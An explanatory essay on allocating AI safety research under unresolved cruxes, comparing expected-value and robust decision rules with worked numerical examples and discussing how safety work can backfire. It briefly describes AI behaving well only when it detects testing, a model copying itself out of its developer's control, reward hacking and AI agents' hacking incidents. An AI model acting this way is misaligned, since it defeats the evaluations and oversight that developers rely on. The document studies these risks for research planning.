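# How to divide AI safety research when the key uncertainties are unresolved

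## What are the cruxes, and why does the choice of research depend on them?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including a loss of human control over it. Some researchers adjust how developers train today's models. Others look for new methods because they doubt that today's will carry over to much more capable systems. Others build tests and monitoring to catch a dangerous model before or during use. Each of these is a research line, a body of work with a common aim and method. A portfolio is a division of limited people, money and computing power among research lines.

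People who fund, direct or do AI safety research have to choose a portfolio before they know several things that affect the choice, such as when very capable AI will arrive or how hard it is to make such a system do what its developers intend. Broadly, they can choose work that will be useful however these uncertainties are resolved, keep their choices easy to reverse, or support research that reduces the uncertainties. Each option has drawbacks, and to judge them, people first have to know which uncertainties matter for the choice.

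### Disagreements and cruxes

The EA Forum wiki entry *Crux* defines a person's crux as a belief on which one of their views depends, so that they would drop the view if they dropped the belief. Its example is someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within a few decades, and who would move to another problem if they stopped expecting it. Two people who disagree can share a crux. In the Alignment Forum's *Double-Crux*, they disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming, and either would switch sides if they changed their mind about whether it has crocodiles in it. *Double Crux*, the post that set out the technique of looking for shared cruxes, advises people to stop trading conclusions and ask what facts about the world would settle the disagreement.

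For someone dividing research effort, a crux is an unresolved question whose answer would change what they should do. Many real disagreements are not cruxes in this sense. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, to debate an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI, ending in systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that both thought the situation serious enough at either probability to need a workable plan, and that both thought it unwise to antagonise China if a global treaty may prove necessary. Their disagreement is therefore not a crux for deciding whether to prepare at all, though it is one for a funder choosing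 between a six-year doctoral programme and a six-month testing project.

*The Crux List*, a very long inventory of questions that shape views about AI catastrophe, reports many interacting disagreements and no compact central one. The five cruxes below are a selection, chosen because each answer favours some lines of research over others.

### Timelines

Timelines are beliefs about when AI able to transform the world will arrive. Short timelines favour work that produces useful results within months on the kind of model that exists now, such as tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and fixes to current training. Work that needs five years to mature loses most of its value, and so does training new researchers, who would finish too late to contribute. Long timelines leave time to develop theory and train researchers, but results that depend on the quirks of a 2026 model may be useless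 for whatever replaces it.

Informed people put the date anywhere from next year to the middle of the century. At the near end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

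Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median for AGI was 2050, which Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports alongside the earlier dates.

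Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform professionals in the top 10% across 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Lee also points to the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later. *Quickly, There's No Time* separates these milestones with some care, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But definitions cannot explain the gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose answers to the same question about the same deadline differed by more than a factor of two.

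Forecasters' track records give some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to rely on the panel's date of 2050, though 18 months of short-range forecasts are weak evidence about 2040.

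There is evidence on the other side too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses in-house data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. The November forecasts also rely heavily on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

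### Progress once AI automates AI research

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against conflating how soon AI takes over AI research with whether progress then keeps accelerating. For acceleration to continue, more capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase the amount of effective research, and that research has to improve capability enough to start the next round. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to think, but he still regards computing power ("compute") as a plausible bottleneck at the second, because experiments need compute as well as labour. He thinks progress might or might not keep accelerating, but expects full automation to make it two to three times faster even if it does not.

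If the self-improvement loop does accelerate out of control, safety work has to be ready before that starts. This makes security against model theft, working monitoring systems and fast checks on new models more valuable. Trial and error becomes less useful, because researchers need time between models to notice a failure, understand it and test a repair. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it helps build its successor. If progress were slower, studying intermediate systems closely would regain its value, because what researchers learn from one generation could still shape the next.

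A research portfolio can therefore assume the right date for automated AI research but the wrong speed of progress afterwards. Someone who expects automation in 2027 and slow progress after it has reason to fund experiments on the systems of 2028. If AI instead rapidly accelerates its own development, those experiments may come too late.

### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how much new understanding and effort it takes to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. It comes in degrees, but the two extremes show how it affects the choice of research. If better versions of current techniques are enough, the most useful work may be to improve those techniques and get developers to use them. If these techniques fail once a system is much more capable than its overseers, improving them further would make models look safer without making them safer, and effort should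 shift to new methods or to gaining time in which someone might find them.

Christiano's position falls between these. In Patel's summary, he expects progress on two familiar problems to help for the next few generations of models. One is the reward hack, a trick by which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended; the other is the quality of the graders that award the scores. For superintelligence he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds. (That is weaker than a claim that alignment will probably fail. Several approaches, each below even odds, could together exceed them if they do not all fail for the same reason.)

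A related crux for Erdil and Kokotajlo was how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. If good behaviour now is strong evidence about far more powerful systems, it strengthens the case for continuing with current training, but otherwise it should have little effect on funding.

### Cooperation among developers and governments

Much safety research helps only if somebody outside the research team acts on it, so which results are usable depends on how far developers and governments will cooperate. If they agree to slow down, methods for verifying compliance become very valuable, especially those that let an inspector check a developer's claims without learning its secrets. Common testing standards also become more valuable, and slow foundational work becomes worthwhile because researchers have the years it needs. Without cooperation, a developer in a race will adopt only safety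 measures that are cheap and quick. Research that makes safety measures cheaper then becomes more valuable, as does security, and proposals that require everyone to stop together lose most of their use.

In late 2026, the signs are mixed on whether AI companies will slow down. After a series of hacking incidents by AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A company gives up little by supporting a voluntary slowdown until it has to hold back a model while a rival does not. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. He worries that China could otherwise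 steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and that the laboratories could then no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Cooperation also changes how to read the timelines. In August the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, clarified that its forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. A funder who expects a serious slowdown has to add the delay separately.

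### AI systems as safety researchers

The last crux is whether AI can do safety research. If it can, AI will later do easily much of what would take people great effort this year, so people should concentrate on preparing to hand the work over. They would need to state the open problems precisely, find ways to check results that no human could have produced, and set aside enough compute. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, delay is harmful, and experienced people should spend their time now on the problems that AI handles worst.

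Christiano's hope for alignment depends on AI systems finding the solution during the intelligence explosion. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, due by March 2028, that would advance alignment as well as deep learning. So far, the evidence that AI can speed up safety research is weaker than the evidence for capabilities research. METR found Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before, but its measure was built on benchmark scores. Benchmarks reward tasks with clear right answers, which are less common in safety research. The newsletter issue *AI #194* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is at least a reason not to assume that skill carries over from capabilities research to safety research.

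Handing alignment research to an AI system is also partly circular, because people can trust its results only if the system is already somewhat aligned or if they can check the results without relying on trust. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, nobody should accept that system's results unchecked, even though it would be the system best able to do the research.

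### What is scarce, and what one more unit adds

Experienced researchers, compute, money and calendar time are all scarce, so funders can't support every line of research and wait to see how the cruxes resolve. Researchers who can pick a good problem and supervise others take years to develop. Compute limits how many experiments they can run and how large a model they can use. Money can buy compute fairly quickly, but it adds experienced researchers slowly, if at all. It can't buy calendar time, although a pause in AI development would provide some.

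These inputs substitute for one another badly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates this for capabilities research with a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. In such a model output grows with the square root of their product:

research output = √(labour × compute)

Doubling both labour and compute doubles output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.4, and doubling output with compute held fixed takes four times the labour. On this basis, Cotra estimates that a two- to threefold speed-up in finding better algorithms implies at least a four- to ninefold speed-up of the researchers. She adds that a tenfold speed-up of each researcher is worth more than ten times as many researchers, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Nobody has shown that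 safety research follows this formula, and theoretical work surely needs less compute than the model assumes. But for safety work that depends on experiments, a funder who pays for more people without adding compute will probably get less than the budget suggests.

The same formula shows why averages mislead. Take two research lines of equal importance, each with one unit of compute, one with 100 researchers and the other with 4. The large line produces 10 units of output and the small one 2, so the large line looks like the success. But the next person to join the large line adds about 0.05 units, and the next to join the small one about 0.24. Someone deciding where to go should look at the second pair of numbers, the marginal results. Past achievements belong to the average, and a famous line may have little left for a newcomer to do. (A very small line may also be small for good reason,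 which no formula will reveal.)

### Expected value, and where it runs out

The standard way to combine results with probabilities is to calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its results over all states, weighted by the probability of each state. A state is one way the cruxes could turn out. The following example uses invented figures and has one crux, whether alignment is tractable, and so two states. A funder thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is tractable and can put a fixed budget into one of three research lines. Each entry is the number of percentage points by which the budget would reduce the chance of catastrophe, beyond the reduction from others' work.

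| Research line | Alignment is tractable (60%) | Alignment is hard (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: improving current training methods | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B: new methods | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |
| C: evaluation and monitoring | 7 | 4 | 5.8 |

The last column comes from multiplying each result by the probability of its state and adding:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2
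- C: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8

Line A has the highest expected value, by a fifth of a percentage point. If p is the probability that alignment is tractable, the expected values are 10p for A, 9 − 8p for B and 4 + 3p for C. A is the best choice only when p is above about 57%. Between roughly 45% and 57% the best choice is C, and below that it is B. A funder who moved from 60% to 55% after one persuasive conversation would have to switch from A to C, so alignment difficulty is a crux for this funder in the strict sense. If A scored 10 in both states, it would be the best choice at any p, and alignment difficulty would not be a crux.

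The calculation requires a complete list of states and a probability for each, and in the real problem we may have neither. Under deep uncertainty, people can at best list some of the possibilities, and they don't agree on the probabilities. The timeline forecasts already show this disagreement. They also show that a careful model gives little protection against surprise. In August, the AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that three different methods predicted similar arrival dates for an AI able to replace a company's programmers. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

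Listing the possible states is no easier. Five cruxes with two answers each make 32 states, and *The Crux List* has far more than five questions. Many of the states would also need probabilities that depend on one another, since a slowdown lengthens timelines and an AI that can do safety research makes alignment less difficult. One can still compute an expected value by choosing some states and weights, but two well-informed funders may choose different ones, calculate correctly, and fund different lines of research. *Quickly, There's No Time* draws a practical rule from the uncertainty about dates alone: a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events take longer.

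## What does it mean for a research strategy to be robust?

A funder who doesn't trust the probabilities can look for research that does well whatever they turn out to be. People call such research robust, but they use the word for two properties, and a strategy can have one without the other.

### Robust results and robust rankings

A research line has robust results if it does acceptably in every state. In the running example, line C (evaluation and monitoring) has robust results because it is worth 7 points if alignment is tractable and 4 if it is hard. Line A (improving current training methods) does not, because it is worth 10 points in one state and nothing in the other.

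A ranking of research lines is robust if it stays the same when the model behind it changes, for example in its probabilities, its estimates of the results, or its assumptions about how research reduces risk. The ranking that puts A first is not robust, because A leads C by only 0.2 points. That lead disappears if the probability of tractable alignment drops from 60% to 55%, or if A's 10 points turn out to be 9.6. Nobody can estimate the effect of a research budget on the chance of catastrophe to within half a point, so the ranking gives little reason to prefer A to C.

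Suppose instead that A were worth 30 points if alignment is tractable and still nothing if it is hard. A would then have the highest expected value as long as the probability that alignment is tractable is above about 24%, so the ranking would be very robust. But a funder who chose A would still face a 40% chance of achieving nothing.

### Three rules that do without probabilities

Under maximin, the most cautious of the standard rules, the funder chooses the option whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, the funder tries to limit missed opportunities instead. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does there than the best option for that state, and the funder chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

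Under robust satisficing, the funder sets a standard for what is good enough and chooses the option that meets it across the widest range of states of the world. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for what is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) noted in *Tough enough?* that philosophers had hardly discussed this rule, although it is popular among analysts who advise on policy under deep uncertainty.

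With 4 points as the standard, the three rules give these results in the running example:

| Research line | Worst result | Regret if tractable | Regret if hard | Worst regret | States with at least 4 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: improving current training methods | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B: new methods | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| C: evaluation and monitoring | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A funder who follows any of the three rules chooses C, while one who maximises expected value at 60% chooses A, by 0.2 points.

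The three rules agree here partly because of the numbers chosen. If A were worth 100 points when alignment is tractable, a funder using maximin would still choose C, because A's worst result would still be 0. Minimax regret would favour A, because the regret from not choosing it would be very large if alignment turned out to be tractable. The result of robust satisficing depends on the standard. If the standard is 1 point, B and C pass in both states. At 5 points, each line passes in one state, so the rule ranks them equally. At 8 points, C fails in both states and comes last.

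### What caution costs

A funder who maximises expected value chooses C when p, the probability that alignment is tractable, is between about 45% and 57%, so C is not only for people who refuse to use probabilities.

Outside that range, C has a lower expected value than the best alternative. The gap is 0.2 points at 60% and 2.3 points at 90%, where A's expected value is 9.0 and C's is 6.7. At 10%, C falls 3.9 points short of B. A funder who is roughly undecided therefore gives up little expected value by choosing the robust option, while one who has good reason to be confident gives up much more.

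Many funders can estimate a range for p but not a precise value. If a funder thinks p is between 40% and 70%, choosing A would give up at most 1.8 points of expected value compared with the best line, which would happen if p were 40%. Choosing B would give up at most 3.6 points, and choosing C at most 0.9. C is therefore a sensible choice for this funder, even though A would be better if p were 60%.

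One common argument for caution does not apply here. People insure their houses because losing everything would hurt them much more than saving the premium would help. But the entries in the table are already reductions in the chance of catastrophe, and the tenth percentage point is worth as much as the first. The case for C therefore has to come from doubts about the probabilities and the estimates. A funder who really is confident in all of them should choose A and accept the 40% chance of having achieved nothing. (That may be an unpleasant prospect for the funder, but it is no worse for everyone else.)

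### Which states are on the list

All three rules depend on which states the funder thought of. Suppose the funder adds a third state, in which alignment is hard and advanced systems behave well whenever they can tell someone is testing them. Say that B is worth 5 points in this state, and that A and C are worth nothing because both rely on how the system behaves under observation.

The rules no longer agree. Maximin now favours B, whose worst result is 1, while the others' is 0. The worst regrets are still 9 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, so minimax regret still favours C. B and C each meet a standard of 4 points in two of the three states, so robust satisficing gives a tie. C looked safe only because the original list left out a state in which evaluation fails.

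Maximin has a particular problem with long lists. If the funder includes even one state in which no research helps, perhaps because a dangerous system arrives before anyone can finish anything, every line has a worst result of 0 and the rule has nothing left to say. Minimax regret copes better, since there is no regret in a state where every option does equally badly. (A research line that could do harm in some state would have a negative entry there, which matters a great deal under maximin.)

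No funder can list states that nobody has imagined. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that an option which does acceptably in all the known states is also more likely to avoid disaster in the unknown ones, but they are not sure that they endorse it. The example of the system that recognises tests is a reason to doubt the argument, because C did acceptably in both original states and then failed completely in the new one.

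### Robust Decision Making, step by step

The best-developed way of dealing with long lists of states is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, created around 2000. It grew partly out of scenario planning, in which people write detailed plans for two or three imagined futures, and partly out of a technique for finding the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong. RDM uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) presents it as a way to use computation to improve decisions without improving predictions.

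An early example from climate research is *Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), which examines whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-emission technology. Standard economics suggests that adding a subsidy wastes money if the market works well. The subsidy might still be worth the money if early buyers make the technology cheaper for later ones, or show them that it works, but nobody knew how large these effects were.

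They first built a model in which simulated businesses choose among three kinds of energy technology, with high, medium and low emissions. The businesses differ in their preferences and attitudes to risk. They learn how well a new technology performs by asking others that have used it, and its price can fall as more of them adopt it.

The model had more than 40 parameters, many of them barely known. Robalino and Lempert searched for plausible combinations of values instead of assigning probabilities to the parameters. They counted a combination as plausible if the model matched energy use and emissions in 1995 and a new technology took at least 20 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market. The search produced 1,611 such combinations, each a plausible future, and projected emissions over the 21st century varied among them by more than a factor of ten.

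The next step was to define three policies. The first was a carbon tax that started at $100 a ton and normally rose by 5% a year. The second was a subsidy that started at 40% of the technology's cost and ended if the technology captured half the market, or if it hadn't reached a fifth of the market after 15 years. The third combined the two. All three were adaptive, meaning that the tax or subsidy changed automatically in response to what happened in the simulated economy.

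Varying every parameter would have taken too long and made the policy comparison too complicated to interpret. The researchers therefore used statistics to find the four parameters that most affected the market share of low-emission technology in 2045, and added a fifth, the damage from climate change. They varied these five over a grid, held the rest at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret, measured in lost economic output, at every point.

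The tax alone was best when businesses were similar and learned little from one another, and when prices fell little as adoption grew. In other cases, the combination was generally better. The subsidy alone was never a good policy.

The researchers brought in probabilities only after this, working backwards to find what a policymaker would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. They found that odds of about 1 to 2 (a probability of roughly a third) that the wider benefits of early adoption are important would be enough to justify the combination. People who disagree about the exact probability can often still agree on whether it is above or below such a threshold.

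Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full range of all the parameters for cases in which the tax alone did better. Apart from those they had already found, the only such cases had no learning, had very little learning and identical preferences, or had energy costs with no effect on economic growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to tell which policy was better.

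The study therefore gives policymakers both a recommendation to choose the combination and a list of the conditions under which it fails, which is more useful than the recommendation alone. But all 1,611 futures come from the same set of equations, so the result could still depend on an assumption they share. In earlier work, the researchers had linked climate damage to each year's emissions rather than to the carbon accumulated in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combination. They also thought their account of how businesses learn from one another was almost certainly a poor description of real networks.

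An analyst could try the same procedure on AI safety research. The reverse use of probabilities carries over easily. In the running example, choosing between A and C requires only a view on whether p is above 57%. Narrowing down the futures would be much harder. Robalino and Lempert could throw out any combination of values that failed to reproduce the energy market of 1995. We have no comparable record of how much past safety research has reduced the chance of catastrophe, so the analyst would have to keep a very wide range of assumptions, including many that reverse the ranking.

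### Does "the widest range" hide a probability?

The basic argument for robustness under deep uncertainty is that a policy can be best on someone's best-guess probabilities but terrible on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The philosopher John Broome disagrees in the case of climate policy, where he thinks people should make the best estimates they can and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad take the argument for robustness seriously, but ask whether robust satisficing avoids using the probabilities that its supporters say are unavailable.

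They worry about what "the widest range of states" means, since somebody has to decide how much each state counts. If the standard in the running example is 5 points, each research line passes in one of the two states. Suppose the funder then divides "alignment is tractable" into two states, one in which AI arrives early and one in which it arrives late, and all the results stay the same. A and C now pass in two of the three states and B in only one. Although nothing about the world or the research has changed, the funder has given tractable alignment twice as much weight as before, which is hard to distinguish from giving it a higher probability.

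This objection matters because of where the rule comes from. RAND researchers trace robust satisficing partly to Martin Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s that explicitly gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight. Rosenhead and colleagues' early measure of robustness was the share of acceptable long-run plans that a first decision leaves open. Using this measure amounts to treating all the plans as equally likely.

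Counting probabilities instead of states does not obviously help. Suppose the funder considers every value of p from 0 to 100% and measures how much of that range gives each line an expected value of at least 5. C passes on two-thirds of the range, and A and B on half each, so C wins. But if giving the values equal weight means treating each as equally likely to be right, the average is 50%, and the funder can calculate expected values at 50%, which are 5.0 for A, 5.0 for B and 5.5 for C. The funder declined to name a probability but has ended up using one. This is a version of an old argument by the statistician Leonard Savage.

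Mogensen and Thorstad reply that equal weights are probabilities only if exactly one value of p is correct and the funder doesn't know which. Some philosophers, notably James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, the correct opinion is imprecise. On this view, no single value of p is correct, and the whole range represents the funder's opinion. The share of the range on which C passes is then more like the share of a committee that supports C than like a probability.

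They are unsure how many people will find this persuasive, and there are reasons for doubt. Writers on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts states, the more common practice in RDM, because exactly one state will turn out to be true.

Maximin and minimax regret avoid the problem because they compare extremes instead of counting states, so dividing a state in two without changing its results doesn't affect either rule. But a single extreme state can determine the choice, however far-fetched it is. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar objection to the version of maximin that uses a range of probabilities, because it ignores how options do under all the moderate ones. A funder who wants to take the whole range into account has to weight it somehow, and it seems better to state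 the weights openly so that others can dispute them.

### Why settle for "good enough"?

Even a funder who accepts the weights might ask why they should aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one. Starr's domain criterion ranks options by the share of the possible probabilities on which each is best. In the running example, B is best on about 45% of the range, A on about 43% and C on about 12%. The criterion therefore ranks B first and C last, although every rule in the table favoured C.

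Simon's original case for satisficing does not settle this, because a funder comparing three research lines can see them all at once. Simon was describing people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first acceptable one because searching takes effort.

Mogensen and Thorstad instead draw on voting theory, treating each possible probability as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter backs only its favourite option, as in most national elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. Voting only for a favourite can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy to the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, these voters divide equally between them, 30% each, and the tax wins with 40%.

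The same thing happens with the research lines. If A and B are the only options, each is best on exactly half of the range. Adding C takes about 7 percentage points of the range from A and 5 from B, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Approval voting with a fixed standard prevents this, because whether one option is acceptable doesn't depend on what else is available. That matters for research funding because people can split or merge research lines more or less at will.

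The argument also counts against minimax regret. Adding a fourth line, D, that is worth nothing if alignment is tractable and 14 points if it is hard raises the best result in the hard state from 9 to 14. The worst regrets become 14 for A, 9 for B, 10 for C and 10 for D. The funder therefore switches from C to B because of an option it won't fund.

This objection applies to the usual practice of RDM analysts, who normally define an acceptable result in terms of regret. They defend the practice on the grounds that policymakers want to avoid choices that will look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that vote-splitting matters much more. They add that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we discovered that nothing could now prevent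 it, and so no choice would involve any regret.

That seems right about catastrophes, but it doesn't settle where a research funder should set the standard. The table shows how much one budget reduces the risk, and there is no particular reason to require 4 points. If the standard rises from 4 to 8, C falls from a clear first place to last. A fixed standard makes sense for deciding how much total risk a society should tolerate. But when a funder compares contributions to reducing that risk, it is hard to say why one would be good enough if a larger one is available.

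Mogensen and Thorstad also acknowledge that, although approval voting may be better than the usual kind of election, one of the voting methods that need no standard of acceptability may be better still. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness with "good enough". A smaller problem is that two options may both be acceptable even though one is better than the other in every state. To deal with this, they suggest using robust satisficing only to draw up a shortlist, and choosing from it on other grounds.

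Theory has not settled the question, and there is very little experience to go on. RDM's developers have written that only empirical tests can establish whether it leads to better decisions. But the policies in question play out over decades, and the existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them. For now, the case for these rules rests mostly on argument. In the running example, the argument for C is strongest when the funder's own range of probabilities is wide.

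### Uses in AI policy

Several people have proposed applying these methods to AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, thinks planning around a forecast tends to fail in one of two ways. Either the parties can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they agree on it and are unprepared when it turns out to be wrong. He recommends RDM instead. He also argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little planning for what everyone would do if prevention failed.

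His main proposal is a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, for example one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, and nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans that list their triggers for action, the steps they would take and the resources they would use. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The organisation running the register would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans.

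This would be useful even to people who can't agree on how likely any scenario is, since they would only have to say what they would do if it happened. But Mengesha only proposed the idea, and did not test it or any rival policy against simulated futures. Mengesha does cite a study in a neighbouring field, in which Mangin, Bluck and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to British state support for nuclear programmes.

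*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* comes closer to the original method. It proposes using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios and designing AI policies that would do well in almost all of them, partly by being robust and partly by adapting. It is a project plan with no results so far, and it leaves open the hardest question for a research funder, which is what equations would connect a policy or a research programme to the chance of catastrophe.

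RAND itself has done something more modest with advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a robot insurgency. Exercises like this can expose gaps in a plan, but they are closer to old-fashioned scenario planning than to RDM, and four runs of one scenario can't show how a policy would do in others.

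In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) defends the approach on different grounds, arguing that it can repair broken communication among experts, decision-makers and the public. That may be its main benefit for AI too, at least until somebody builds a model that can credibly rank lines of research.

In the meantime, a funder can do a small version by hand. The five cruxes produce 32 states, so three research lines would need 96 entries, most of them guesses. The funder could change the guesses one at a time to see which ones alter the choice. Probably only a few would.

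## Can safety research do more harm than good?

A research line can help in most states and still do harm on average. Suppose one lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in every state but one, and in that state raises it by 20 points, perhaps by persuading a developer to release a dangerous system. Its expected value is positive only if the bad state has a probability below about 9%. If that probability is 8%, the line lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 points on average, and if it is 10%, the line raises it by 0.2 points. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely, so a funder could know that the line will probably help and still not know whether its expected value is positive.

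Safety research might do this kind of harm in at least four ways, and evidence could in principle show whether each of them happens.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is the progress in AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Some of it is hard to avoid, because a model that does what people ask is also a better product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF makes models better behaved but also easier to sell, and the revenue helps pay for more capable ones.

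Suppose that line A in the running example (improving current training methods) brings dangerous AI closer and so adds 2 points of risk whether alignment is tractable or hard. A is then worth 8 points in the first case and −2 in the second, and its expected value falls from 6.0 to 4.0. The expected value stays positive as long as the probability that alignment is tractable is above 20%. But a spillover much too small to make A harmful can still change which line is best. If A adds more than 0.2 points of risk, line C (evaluation and monitoring) has a higher expected value than A, provided C adds none.

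The most common reply is that companies would have made the same advances anyway. That is plausible for anything that improves a product, but it means the research did less good as well as less harm. If a company would have developed a technique six months later, the safety researchers gained only six months of safer models. Fear of spillover also has drawbacks. In the discussion below Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), one commenter argues that it has put researchers off trying concrete new ideas, and that this has slowed progress on hard safety problems more than it has slowed capabilities. Another commenter has the opposite impression but concedes that the question would be hard to study objectively.

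Researchers could test part of this question by training otherwise identical models with and without a safety technique and measuring how much their general abilities differ. It is harder to find out how long companies would have taken to invent the technique themselves. If several groups published the same idea within a few months of one another, companies probably would not have taken long.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

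Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well release it if the only problems left are illegible. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

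For example, suppose researchers will solve the visible problem in six years and the less visible one in five. If the leaders wait only for the visible problem to be solved, both will be solved by the time they release the system. But if extra funding brings the visible problem's solution forward to year four, the leaders will release the system a year before anyone solves the other problem. The funding would have done no such harm if it had gone to the less visible problem, or if the leaders had known about both problems and waited for both solutions.

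For this reason, Dai thinks it is more important to make less visible problems visible than to work on solving problems of either kind. A solution to a problem that leaders don't recognise would probably never reach the systems they release. Two of the problems Dai lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* are that people trying to do good tend to neglect risks, and that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy before they can safely help with safety research. Once leaders recognise a problem, working on its solution may start to do harm if other problems are still hidden. Researchers should then move on to other problems, which is hard when their jobs depend on the programme.

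All of this assumes that unsolved problems hold back releases. One commenter doubts it, because many known problems are unsolved and leaders have not stopped releasing systems. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident with the company's chatbot, Grok. One contract is weak evidence, though, and the hacking incidents of 2026 did lead several company heads to support a slowdown, at least in words. If leaders release systems on a fixed commercial schedule, solving a visible problem before the release date is a gain because it doesn't bring the release forward.

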